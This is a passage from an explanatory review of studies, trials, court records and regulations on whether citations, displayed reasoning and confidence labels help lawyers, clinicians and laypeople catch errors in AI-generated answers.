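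Zhu and colleagues applied the score to answers from seven models on mathematics and factual questions, using three other models as raters. The more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because the raters missed more of those models' wrong answers. The researchers also followed two smaller models through training. For one of them, Tulu 3.1, raters caught 71.7% of the wrong answers in the v_FP group on a set of school arithmetic problems, but 60.2% after the next stage, which trained the model towards answers that people prefer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes all answers more fluent, including wrong ones.

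The difference between models could also arise because a more accurate model gets only the harder questions wrong, and errors on hard questions are harder to spot however the model justifies them. The four groups correct for this only roughly. A very accurate model also leaves few errors to study. If it gets 95% of 200 questions right, the two terms for wrong answers are calculated from ten answers in total. The result is a good reason not to assume that explanations improve with accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that they get worse.

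Changing only the style of a justification had little effect. On the arithmetic problems, rewriting it as numbered steps slightly lowered the score for all three models tested. This is a further reason to doubt that a tidy format such as CREAC helps a lawyer find mistakes. Adding new information helped more. In one method, a stronger model checked each factual claim in the justification and marked the doubtful ones in the text, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

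These scores come from model raters, but Zhu and colleagues also ran a small study with 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics test. Each student judged eight answers to competition problems without a justification and eight with one. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them, a difference of about four judgements out of 152 in each condition. The study is far too small to show that justifications did harm, but its results make a large benefit for these students unlikely.

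The model raters improved much more. When they had to judge immediately, without reasoning first, justifications raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a justification helps most when it gives readers information they could not work out themselves. By that argument, displayed steps should help a trainee doctor more than a specialist, though the study of GPT-4V's medical answers suggests that a trainee would also miss more of the flaws in those steps.

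### What a confidence label means to readers

Some tools put a label such as "high confidence" beside an answer, which takes less time to read than a source or an explanation. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied such labels in *When Should I Trust This?* through eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users and an experiment with 5,151 more. Several of the researchers worked at the time for Meta, which makes a chatbot.

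Interviewees disagreed about what 85% confidence meant, and several switched between meanings during the same interview. Some thought the answer had an 85% chance of being right. Others thought that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that the figure described how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Reading a label this way could discourage a doctor from making the check that the hospital is relying on her to make.

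In the survey, nearly everyone said they checked AI answers at least occasionally, but only 14 of the 1,000 said they always did. The most common methods were searching online, looking at the sources the AI provided and seeing what other people had written. The survey relies on people's own accounts, so it may overstate how much they check. Interview participants said they might skip the sources when in a hurry.

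In the experiment, each participant saw one chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and most participants also saw a confidence label, a percentage or links to sources. These indicators had a small effect on people's first impressions of the chatbot, which disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. For medical questions, people were sceptical whichever indicator they saw. The experiment mainly measured ratings of accuracy, trust and general impression, so it is weak evidence about whether these indicators would lead people to open a source or reject a wrong answer.

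### Lay participants, short tasks and planted errors

The participants in these experiments were members of the public or students, and professionals may be more or less ready than they were to accept an AI answer. A pharmacist might reject a wrong dose from memory, while a lawyer who knows an area well might accept a familiar-sounding rule more quickly than a cautious beginner would. Irons and colleagues suggest that professionals who are responsible for the quality of a dataset may be less inclined to accept a model's explanation, but only trials with professionals can test this.

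The stakes were also low. Kim and colleagues paid participants $3.75 for about 15 minutes' work, and accepting a wrong answer did not affect any legal case or patient. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, over-reliance fell when participants were paid more for correct answers, so higher stakes might lead to more checking.

Other features of the experiments probably made people check more than they would at work. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. These participants opened sources in 64% of cases, compared with 26% in the online experiment, where nobody was watching. Irons and colleagues excluded articles when participants had barely opened the supporting material, so their estimates describe only people who looked at it. A busy official who looks at nothing will catch fewer errors.

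A typical session lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and in the experiments that controlled the error rate, 30% to 50% of the answers were wrong. A clinician may use a tool for months and rarely see it fail. She has more time to learn its weaknesses, but also more reason to stop checking its answers. None of these experiments followed anyone long enough to see which happens.

The planted errors may also have been easier to catch than real ones. In one of Irons and colleagues' examples, the AI placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada, which a single sentence in the article is enough to correct. Audits of medical and legal answers find subtler errors, such as a recommendation that is stronger than the guideline or a real case cited for a point it doesn't make. No experiment here deliberately paired a false claim with a genuine source that supports most of it. Readers with retrieved passages caught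 about 81% of the planted errors, but they would probably catch fewer of the subtler errors. The experiments also asked people to judge only what the AI had written, so they didn't measure how often readers notice when an answer leaves out an exception or a patient's allergy.

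## Trials with lawyers, clinicians and officials

Most laboratory experiments test members of the public. Professionals know more about their subject, which gives them some protection against wrong AI answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms, all shown with a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists chose the right category 45.5% of the time and inexperienced ones 19.8%. When it was correct, both groups were right about 80% of the time.

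These radiologists saw no sources or reasoning, so the experiment cannot show whether either would have helped. To test such a feature, a trial gives two groups the same AI answers and shows the citations or reasoning steps to only one. Most trials with professionals instead compare people who have the tool with people who don't, which tests the whole product. If nurses make fewer mistakes with a source-linked tool than with a printed guideline, it may be because the tool's answers are usually right, even if no nurse opens a link.

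### Law students with two kinds of tool

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) assigned upper-level law students to work with Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview or without AI. Vincent AI is a legal tool that answers from retrieved sources, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, had no such collection to search. The six tasks included drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports 127 students, while *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, from Clio, the company that now sells Vincent, reports 137.

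Vincent and o1-preview both improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by 50% to 130% where the gain was statistically significant. In the 2025 version of the study, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, the gains were about 38% to 115% with Vincent and 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

That version also counted the hallucinations in the finished work. There were 3 with Vincent, 4 without AI and 11 with o1-preview, according to *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from vLex, which then owned Vincent. The difference between 3 and 4 is too small to support the release's claim that Vincent "hallucinates even less than human researchers". The higher count with o1-preview may also be due to chance. If each condition produced the same number of assignments and the errors were independent, a split at least as uneven as 4 and 11 would occur by chance about 12%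 of the time.

The counts also reflect both the tool's mistakes and the students' checking. Three invented cases could remain in the finished work because the tool invented 20 and students caught 17, or because it invented three and nobody checked. Vincent and o1-preview also differed in their underlying models and interfaces, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of Vincent's citations.

An experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing how a tool presents its output. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, report that it compared AI summaries and AI highlighting of legal complaints in a study of 206 law students. Highlighting cut task time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The difference may be because highlighting directs readers to the original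 words. The experiment did not test whether students noticed errors in an AI answer.

In a newer trial, described by Midwest Frontier AI, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz had about 100 students use Gemini 2.5 Pro either from the start or only for a final edit. In the American Arbitration Association interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says that stronger writers sometimes did worse after revising with AI, and suggests that tiredness, time pressure and too much deference to the AI may have contributed.

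All of these participants were students. Tan and colleagues (2025) tested a tool with practising lawyers, but only four. According to Worledge and colleagues, the tool saved the lawyers substantial time when checking dataset licences, but the study did not measure any change in accuracy. None of these legal trials gave two groups the same answers with and without citations, so they do not show whether citations help lawyers find errors.

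### Doctors given wrong advice

Several medical trials also compare whole products with ordinary practice. In one by Goh and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a later trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested how wrong AI advice affects doctors' diagnoses. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. Half the doctors got the original recommendations,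 and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which version each participant had received. They gave credit for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the altered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the altered advice.

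The 14 points probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. If the altered advice did harm only in the three cases with errors, the loss in those cases averaged about 28 points. Consulting the AI was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants did. But every doctor was offered AI advice, so the trial had no measure of how the group with altered advice would have done without any.

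The trial isolates the effect of wrong advice. A hospital can conclude from it that a training course is not enough protection. Because the trial did not vary sources or reasoning, it does not show whether citations would add protection.

In a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on the average judgement of three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a feature test because only the warnings differed between the groups, but it cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. Doctors can use such warnings to decide which cases to look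 at closely, but the warnings don't include anything to check the answer against.

*AI Consilium* also describes a test of visual explanations, an older form of AI explanation. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations, which made their diagnoses less accurate. Adding visual explanations did not remove the harm.

### Reasoning steps for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of displayed reasoning in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

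The table shows how often GPT-4 was right in each format and how the radiologists responded. For the list, "right" and "wrong" refer to the first diagnosis.

| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4 right | Gain over radiologists without AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 13 of 20 | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points | 30% |

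The ranges in the last column separate cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct from those where it was not. Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists given the reasoning steps also did 7.2 points better than those given only the diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. This fits the comparison with the list of five, but not the comparison with the diagnosis alone. Radiologists followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses with the steps and 25% to 31% with only the diagnosis. The difference was clearer for correct diagnoses, of which radiologists followed 91% to 94% with the steps and 81% to 90% with only the diagnosis.

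Part of the gain may also come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning changed some of its diagnoses, and it got one more case right than when it gave only a diagnosis. One case is five percentage points, so this could explain much of the 7.2-point difference. But the group with reasoning steps still did better after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct.

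Spitzer and colleagues also compared the groups on only those cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format. The group that saw the steps was right 94.0% of the time and the group that saw only the diagnosis 89.6%, but the researchers found no significant effect of the steps. Judging by the group sizes and percentages, only eight cases met this condition, which is too few to rule out a real benefit. A cleaner trial would fix the diagnosis in advance and vary only whether the radiologist sees the steps.

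SCOUT, a trial registered as NCT07414966, does not isolate the effect of displayed reasoning either, because cardiologists see reasoning in both conditions. Syfrah (2026) reproduces a registry record from February 2026, when the trial was "not yet recruiting". Seven cardiologists were to review AI diagnoses of coronary heart disease. In the comparison condition, they would review all 54 cases with the model's prediction and reasoning. In the SCOUT condition, software would accept a diagnosis automatically when its measures of uncertainty were low, and the cardiologists would see the reasoning and the results of an automated audit only for the remaining cases.

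The main outcome is the average review time per case, which should fall simply because no doctor reads the cases that the software accepts. Diagnostic accuracy is a secondary outcome. If the model gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, no cardiologist will see its reasoning.

### Citations that seemed to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how doctors use citations. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines and a textbook on skin disease and gives an answer with the passages it used. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each one, they saw CORA's answer, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own answer.

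The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The trial had no comparison group without citations, and some doctors may have improved by thinking about the question again, so the increase reflects the whole procedure, not just the citations.

The decisions in which either the doctor or CORA was right, but not both, show how the doctors used the citations:

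| Doctor's rating of the passages | Who was right at first | Decisions | What the doctor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | CORA | 121 | 93 (77%) switched to the right answer |
| At least one supports CORA's answer | the doctor | 23 | 15 (65%) gave up the right answer |
| None supports CORA's answer | CORA | 50 | 17 (34%) switched to the right answer |
| None supports CORA's answer | the doctor | 25 | 2 (8%) gave up the right answer |

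When doctors thought a passage supported CORA's answer, they usually accepted it, even if their own had been right. This was often reasonable, since CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements where they saw support (84%). But it was also right in 50 of the 75 where they saw none (67%), and in those cases the doctors missed 33 chances to correct their own mistakes. Apparent support seems to have influenced them more than it should have.

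Laypeople often miss errors because they never open the source. These doctors had to rate every passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted, but most of those who had been right still switched to a wrong answer when a passage seemed to support it. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing which answer is correct. The most dangerous citation for a doctor may therefore be one that is nearly right, like the quotations in the audits of medical answers that support only part of a claim.

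The evidence for this is thin because the 65% is based on 23 decisions. The doctors also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found the answer convincing for other reasons and then rated the passages generously. Chanda and colleagues recommend an experiment that shows doctors both right and wrong answers, with passages that support the answer, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages. Unlike their own study, this would isolate the effect of citations on doctors.

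### Reviewing debt cases for a court

Worledge and colleagues tested a tool for reviewing requests for default judgments in debt cases. A court can grant a default judgment to the company that now owns a debt when the person sued over it doesn't respond. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles receive as many as 30,000 of these requests a year and spend about four minutes on each. In an audit of 188 judgments that the court had granted, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment entirely.

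In the tool, Default Assistant, a model first picks out relevant quotations and tables from the case file. Software finds each one in the original and copies it from there, and the model then writes a recommendation from these verified extracts. The reviewer sees the tool's assessment of whether a legal requirement is satisfied, with a short explanation and links to the highlighted pages.

In the trial, 66 law students took the role of court staff. After 80 minutes of training, each reviewed 12 cases with or without the tool, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent about a quarter less time on each requirement.

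Readers can estimate from the published rates which mistakes the tool prevented. The table combines the five requirements on which at least one case had a defect.

| Mistake (derived) | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a defect (of 89) | about 22 | about 14 |
| Rejected a requirement that the case met (of 931) | about 128 | about 70 |

Nearly nine in ten of the mistakes avoided were wrongful rejections, which delay the debt company. The evidence of improvement is weaker for missed defects, which can leave people paying money they do not owe. In six of the eight additional defects caught, the request asked for more than the original complaint did. Both groups missed three of the six defects in the company's proof that it owned the debt.

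Students using the tool caught most of its wrong recommendations but accepted some on requirements that students without it had judged correctly. Court staff have more experience and much less time, so their results could be better or worse. The trial shows that this product helped students, but it doesn't show whether the citation links contributed, because no group saw the recommendations without them.

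Trials on default judgments may also be a poor guide to policy work, where officials must judge whether a briefing fairly represents the evidence. The evaluations of Consult involved officials but measured agreement on themes. The Home Office's asylum pilot gave caseworkers summaries without references to the transcript, so it could not show whether references would have helped them find errors.

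## Records of everyday use and of errors that were not caught

Logs of conversations and searches show what people do with AI answers outside of trials. Trial participants know that researchers are studying them, and they usually have time set aside for the task. Court decisions, corrected reports and scans of published papers show errors that were missed by the people who should have checked for them.

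### Replies to chatbot answers

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The conversations came from ShareChat, which collects chats that people made public, and WildChat, which collects ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. A model labelled each user's reply. In 368,644 pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, and the figures below cover only those pairs.

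Of these answers, 31.9% appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a written web address. For example, a chatbot might tell the tenant that "according to official guidance" he has 21 days to appeal, without saying which guidance. Answers that mentioned an authority were barely more likely than others to include an address.

Both figures are uncertain. The software looked for set phrases, and in a small check only 67% of its matches appealed to an authority, which would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%. The 1.33% may be too low because the collections did not always preserve the sources that users saw. In Perplexity's records, 39.8% of the answers worded like citations had no link or source attached. Biswas and Lin describe this as material missing from the records, so it does not show that users had no source to open.

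Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers. Questioning includes asking for a source or asking "Are you sure?", and disputing means saying the answer is wrong or offering a correction. One reviewer agreed with 89% of the model's question labels and 92% of its dispute labels, but nobody measured how many questions and disputes the model missed.

The 28.7% doesn't measure how many answers people verified, because the records don't include clicks or visits to other websites. A lawyer who looks up the statute, finds that the answer is right and asks her next question counts as having accepted it. A user who asks "Are you sure?" counts as having checked, although he has only asked the same system again. Someone who spots an error and leaves without replying isn't counted at all.

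Conversations also varied widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing.

Biswas and Lin found that users were more likely to question or dispute answers that contained a web address, even among answers from the same platform. Links may prompt closer reading, but users who are already sceptical may also get more links because they ask for them.

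### Clicks on sources in search summaries

Browsing records can show whether people open a source. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used data from 900 American adults who agreed to let an app track their browsing. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary above the ordinary results.

Users clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to those pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

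The 1% may be slightly too low because Pew collected only the first three links in each summary, and most summaries cited three or more sources. Pew also repeated the searches in April to see what each page contained, and some summaries may have changed by then. The summaries do not account for the whole gap between 8% and 15%, because Google shows them more often for long searches and questions, which may lead to fewer clicks anyway.

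In the online experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants opened sources in 26% of cases. A lower rate is to be expected for Google searches, since many don't need checking, and a professional preparing a court filing has far more reason to click. Still, if almost nobody opens a source, it can do little to correct errors as people read them. Most of the errors described in the rest of this section were found later by someone else who read the document.

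### *Mata v. Avianca*

The best-known case of invented citations began with an injury claim against the airline Avianca. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply to the airline's request to dismiss the claim. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that their filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist and included quotations from them.

When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is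 not 'existing law.'"

The airline's lawyers could challenge the citations without seeing the ChatGPT conversation, because they could look for the cases in a legal database. The claimant's lawyers could have done the same, but the copies they filed came from ChatGPT, which had invented the cases.

### Totals in the Charlotin database

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public list of court decisions about AI hallucinations. He normally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, though he also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list leaves out false citations that no court discussed.

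*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Vaquill, a legal software company, analysed the list in October, when it had 2,184 cases. Of the 1,492 from the United States, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The US cases involving lawyers numbered 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to the time of Vaquill's analysis.

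It is less clear whether the problem is still growing. Legal Reader reports 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025, and concludes that it is accelerating. But Robert's figures for all countries fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. The two sets of figures are compatible if most of the increase came in late 2025.

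The fall may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin also adds older cases as he finds them. Robert's 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which would leave 944 cases from earlier years if he counts cases by the date of the decision. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported only about 712 at the end of 2025. If so, Charlotin added about 25% of the pre-2026 cases after that, and the counts for recent quarters may rise in the same way.

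Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline. That is plausible, although *Who Checks the Citations?* found no steady improvement in ChatGPT. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully, or judges may have stopped writing about every invented case.

### Kinds of error

Legal Reader also gives the results of an analysis by LawDistrict of 3,609 errors in these cases.

| Error | Share of errors | How an opponent can find it |
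|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 53% | Look for the case in a legal database |
| Real case, misrepresented | 26% | Read the case and compare it with the claim |
| False quotation | 20% | Search the decision for the quoted words |

One filing can contain all three. Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten invented cases, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation.

An invented case is certainly easier to detect than a misrepresented one, so the ratio of about two to one that LawDistrict found doesn't show that AI tools invent cases twice as often as they misrepresent them. Suppose a set of filings contains 1,000 cases of each kind, and opponents and judges catch 80% of the inventions but only 40% of the misrepresentations (both percentages are made up). The court records will then contain 800 invented cases and 400 misrepresented ones, even though the two errors were equally common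 in the filings.

### Who found the errors in court filings

For Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, Riana Pfefferkorn analysed 114 US cases from the database. In each case, opposing lawyers, the court or both had identified errors in a lawyer's filing. Ninety percent of the law firms involved were small or had only one lawyer. These firms may rely more on AI or have fewer people to check drafts, but large firms may also correct more errors before anyone outside sees them.

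In the trademark case *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, the opposing lawyer reported 13 invented citations and eight real cases with false quotations, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. The court later found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in the brief did not exist. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) says the lawyer who filed the brief had put it through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. His client lost the case by default after he repeatedly filed false citations, and the court awarded the opposing lawyer $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

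Lawyers can also catch errors in a court's own opinions. Cronkite News (2025) reports that Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion after a lawyer pointed out false quotations and misstated rulings. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate retracted an order that contained false information from the AI search tool Perplexity. He blamed a clerk and said the draft had skipped the normal review. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the order cited a nonexistent appeals decision, invented parts of the disputed law and attributed statements to people who did not exist. In October 2026, the appeals court sent the case to a different judge.

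Law360 Canada reports at least 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions between January 2024 and March 2026. Only seven of those decisions were from 2024. Like Charlotin's list, this count includes only citations that a court or tribunal identified as false.

### Reports by governments and consultants

A government or consulting report has no opposing lawyer whose job is to attack it. In October 2025, Willison noted that Deloitte would partially refund the Australian government for a $440,000 report that contained several errors, including invented references. Deloitte had admitted using generative AI to help produce it. If an official has already copied a false reference into a briefing, a refund won't correct it.

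The Preamble discusses the White House's "Make America Healthy Again" report, on the declining health of American children, as an example of a document with fabricated sources. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, June 2026) reported that the consulting firm's publication was full of AI hallucinations. The article also included a warning from GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, that hallucinated citations are increasing.

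These cases show that a well-known name on a report's cover does not guarantee that anyone checked the references, but we cannot infer from them how many other policy reports have the same fault.

GPTZero's scan of papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, shows how an outsider can look for such errors systematically. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) explains that software searched the web and academic databases for each reference and tested its links. GPTZero's staff then checked the references that the software could not find. They judged that 100 were probably invented, in 53 of the 4,841 papers scanned. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of those papers before the conference accepted it.

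### Invented references in research papers

The NeurIPS scan covered most of the accepted papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them, so it can give a rate, at least for invented references. Researchers have made similar counts for journals.

Deutschlandfunk Nova, a German radio station, reports that a study in the journal *PNAS* examined the references in half a million research articles published between January 2023 and March 2026. The study found more than 1,100 references that were probably invented, and the rate rose over the period. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 such references.

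| Papers scanned | Invented references found | Per 1,000 papers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, 4,841 papers | 100 | 20.7 |
| *PNAS* study, about 500,000 articles | over 1,100 | 2.2 |
| Topaz and colleagues, about 2.5 million papers | 4,046 | 1.6 |

The two journal counts are similar, but they may not be fully independent, because both projects involved researchers from the United States and Finland. The NeurIPS rate covers only 2025, while the other two are averages over about three years in which the problem grew. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues found in their audit an invented reference in one in 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026.

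Some of these fabricated references may not have come from AI. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* says the researchers also list deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, as possible causes. Their automated checker had a precision of 91%, so some of the references it flagged may be real.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), by Zhao and colleagues, gives a much higher estimate. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), it estimates about 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone, in four collections of papers. The collections include preprints, which authors post before any journal has reviewed them, and the figure is not a count of confirmed inventions. Still, the gap is large enough to treat any single total with caution.

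Zhao and colleagues also estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations in papers submitted to the preprint site arXiv get through its moderation, which is not designed to check references. The citations then enter bibliographic databases through published papers. This could make later checks less reliable, because a search for an invented paper may find an entry for it. A published US court decision in Charlotin's list begins with an editor's warning about the same risk: the decision discusses citations that are wrong or do not exist, and the publisher has removed any links to them.

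These scans measure only whether a cited work exists. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, told Retraction Watch that the bigger problem is AI-generated citations that are not wholly invented. The audits of medical and legal answers support his view, because they found far more real sources that only partly backed a claim than invented ones.

### Why caught errors do not give a rate

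Charlotin's list and the consulting cases are different from the scans, because an error enters the record only if someone notices it and makes it public. For court filings, the number of recorded errors is roughly:

filings prepared with AI × errors per filing × share that someone catches × share that a court writes about

The number of cases in Charlotin's list fell by 19% from the first to the third quarter of 2026, but the cause is not known. Filings may have contained fewer errors, or the number of bad filings may have stayed the same while the share that courts wrote about fell, for example from 50% to 41%.

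In July 2025, when Charlotin's list had 206 cases, he told the American broadcaster NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more", according to MPR News (2025). In November 2026, when the list was more than ten times as long, he told Robert that there were not that many, "all things considered". Both comments can be true, because thousands of errors may still be a small share of all court filings.

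The same problem affects comparisons between groups and products. People without lawyers account for most of the US cases, but nobody knows how many of them use AI, so their error rate may be higher or lower than that of lawyers. Courts name ChatGPT more often than any other tool, perhaps only because more people use it. Medicine hardly appears in these records, but this doesn't show that its use of AI is safe, because a doctor's question to an AI tool rarely becomes a public document that an opponent has a reason to check.

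The records show that citations let people find errors without access to the AI system. In Vaquill's count, the tool was unidentified or only implied in 466 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers. Opponents and judges could still establish that a cited case did not exist or did not contain the quoted words.

This protection depends on a reader who has the document, the skill to check it and a reason to do so. Charlotin lists a case in which a bank's lawyers spotted invented citations in a brief by a man representing himself. If the bank had filed the invented citations, he might not have known how to look them up. In an undefended debt case, no opponent reads the filing, and asylum applicants do not see the Home Office's summaries of their interviews.

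## What laws and professional rules require, and who can inspect what

Opposing parties in a court case can challenge a false citation because they receive the filing. In a clinic or a ministry, whether anyone can check an AI answer depends more on regulation, contracts and professional duties. Few of these rules mention citations or reasoning steps. Most either make a person responsible for checking the output or require the seller to provide information needed to check it.

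### Medical software that a clinician can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating patients as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's record, clinical studies or guidelines.
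3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), last reissued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The guidance is not binding, and a company may meet the fourth condition in another way. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, list the information the software needs, and describe in plain language its method, its data and the results of clinical studies. The output should also include the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. If the software relies on a guideline, the clinician should be able to see which version.

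In one of the FDA's examples, software ranks depression treatments for a doctor using a database of clinical studies. It shows which details it took from the patient's record, but it fails the fourth condition because the doctor cannot open the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient. In another example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. It fails partly because the doctor cannot tell which variables most influenced the recommendation.

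The guidance therefore covers parts of support, faithfulness and completeness. A doctor with the full reports can check support. Knowing which variables were influential is part of faithfulness, and a warning about missing data helps with completeness, but only for the patient's own information.

A citation alone would not meet these recommendations. The nurse who asks about a blood pressure target would also need to see which facts about the man the tool had used and how they matched the guideline. Displayed steps could show her that match, but in tests with planted hints, the steps sometimes left out what had changed the answer. A summary of the evidence would fall short for the same reason as the depression software, unless she could open the studies behind it.

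Tools for urgent decisions fail the fourth condition however good their citations are, because the FDA considers a clinician unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. A tool for diagnosing sudden breathlessness in an emergency department would probably fail for this reason.

The guidance never mentions language models. At a public briefing in March 2026, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software using a language model may meet the fourth condition if it can "sufficiently enable" independent review, but he did not say what would be sufficient. The agency may ask a company for usability testing to show that its software enables such review, but it had no specific recommendations on what kind of testing to do.

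A company could therefore qualify by giving clinicians suitable material to review, without showing that clinicians catch errors when they use it. Doctors in the trial by Chanda and colleagues had such material and still accepted some wrong answers.

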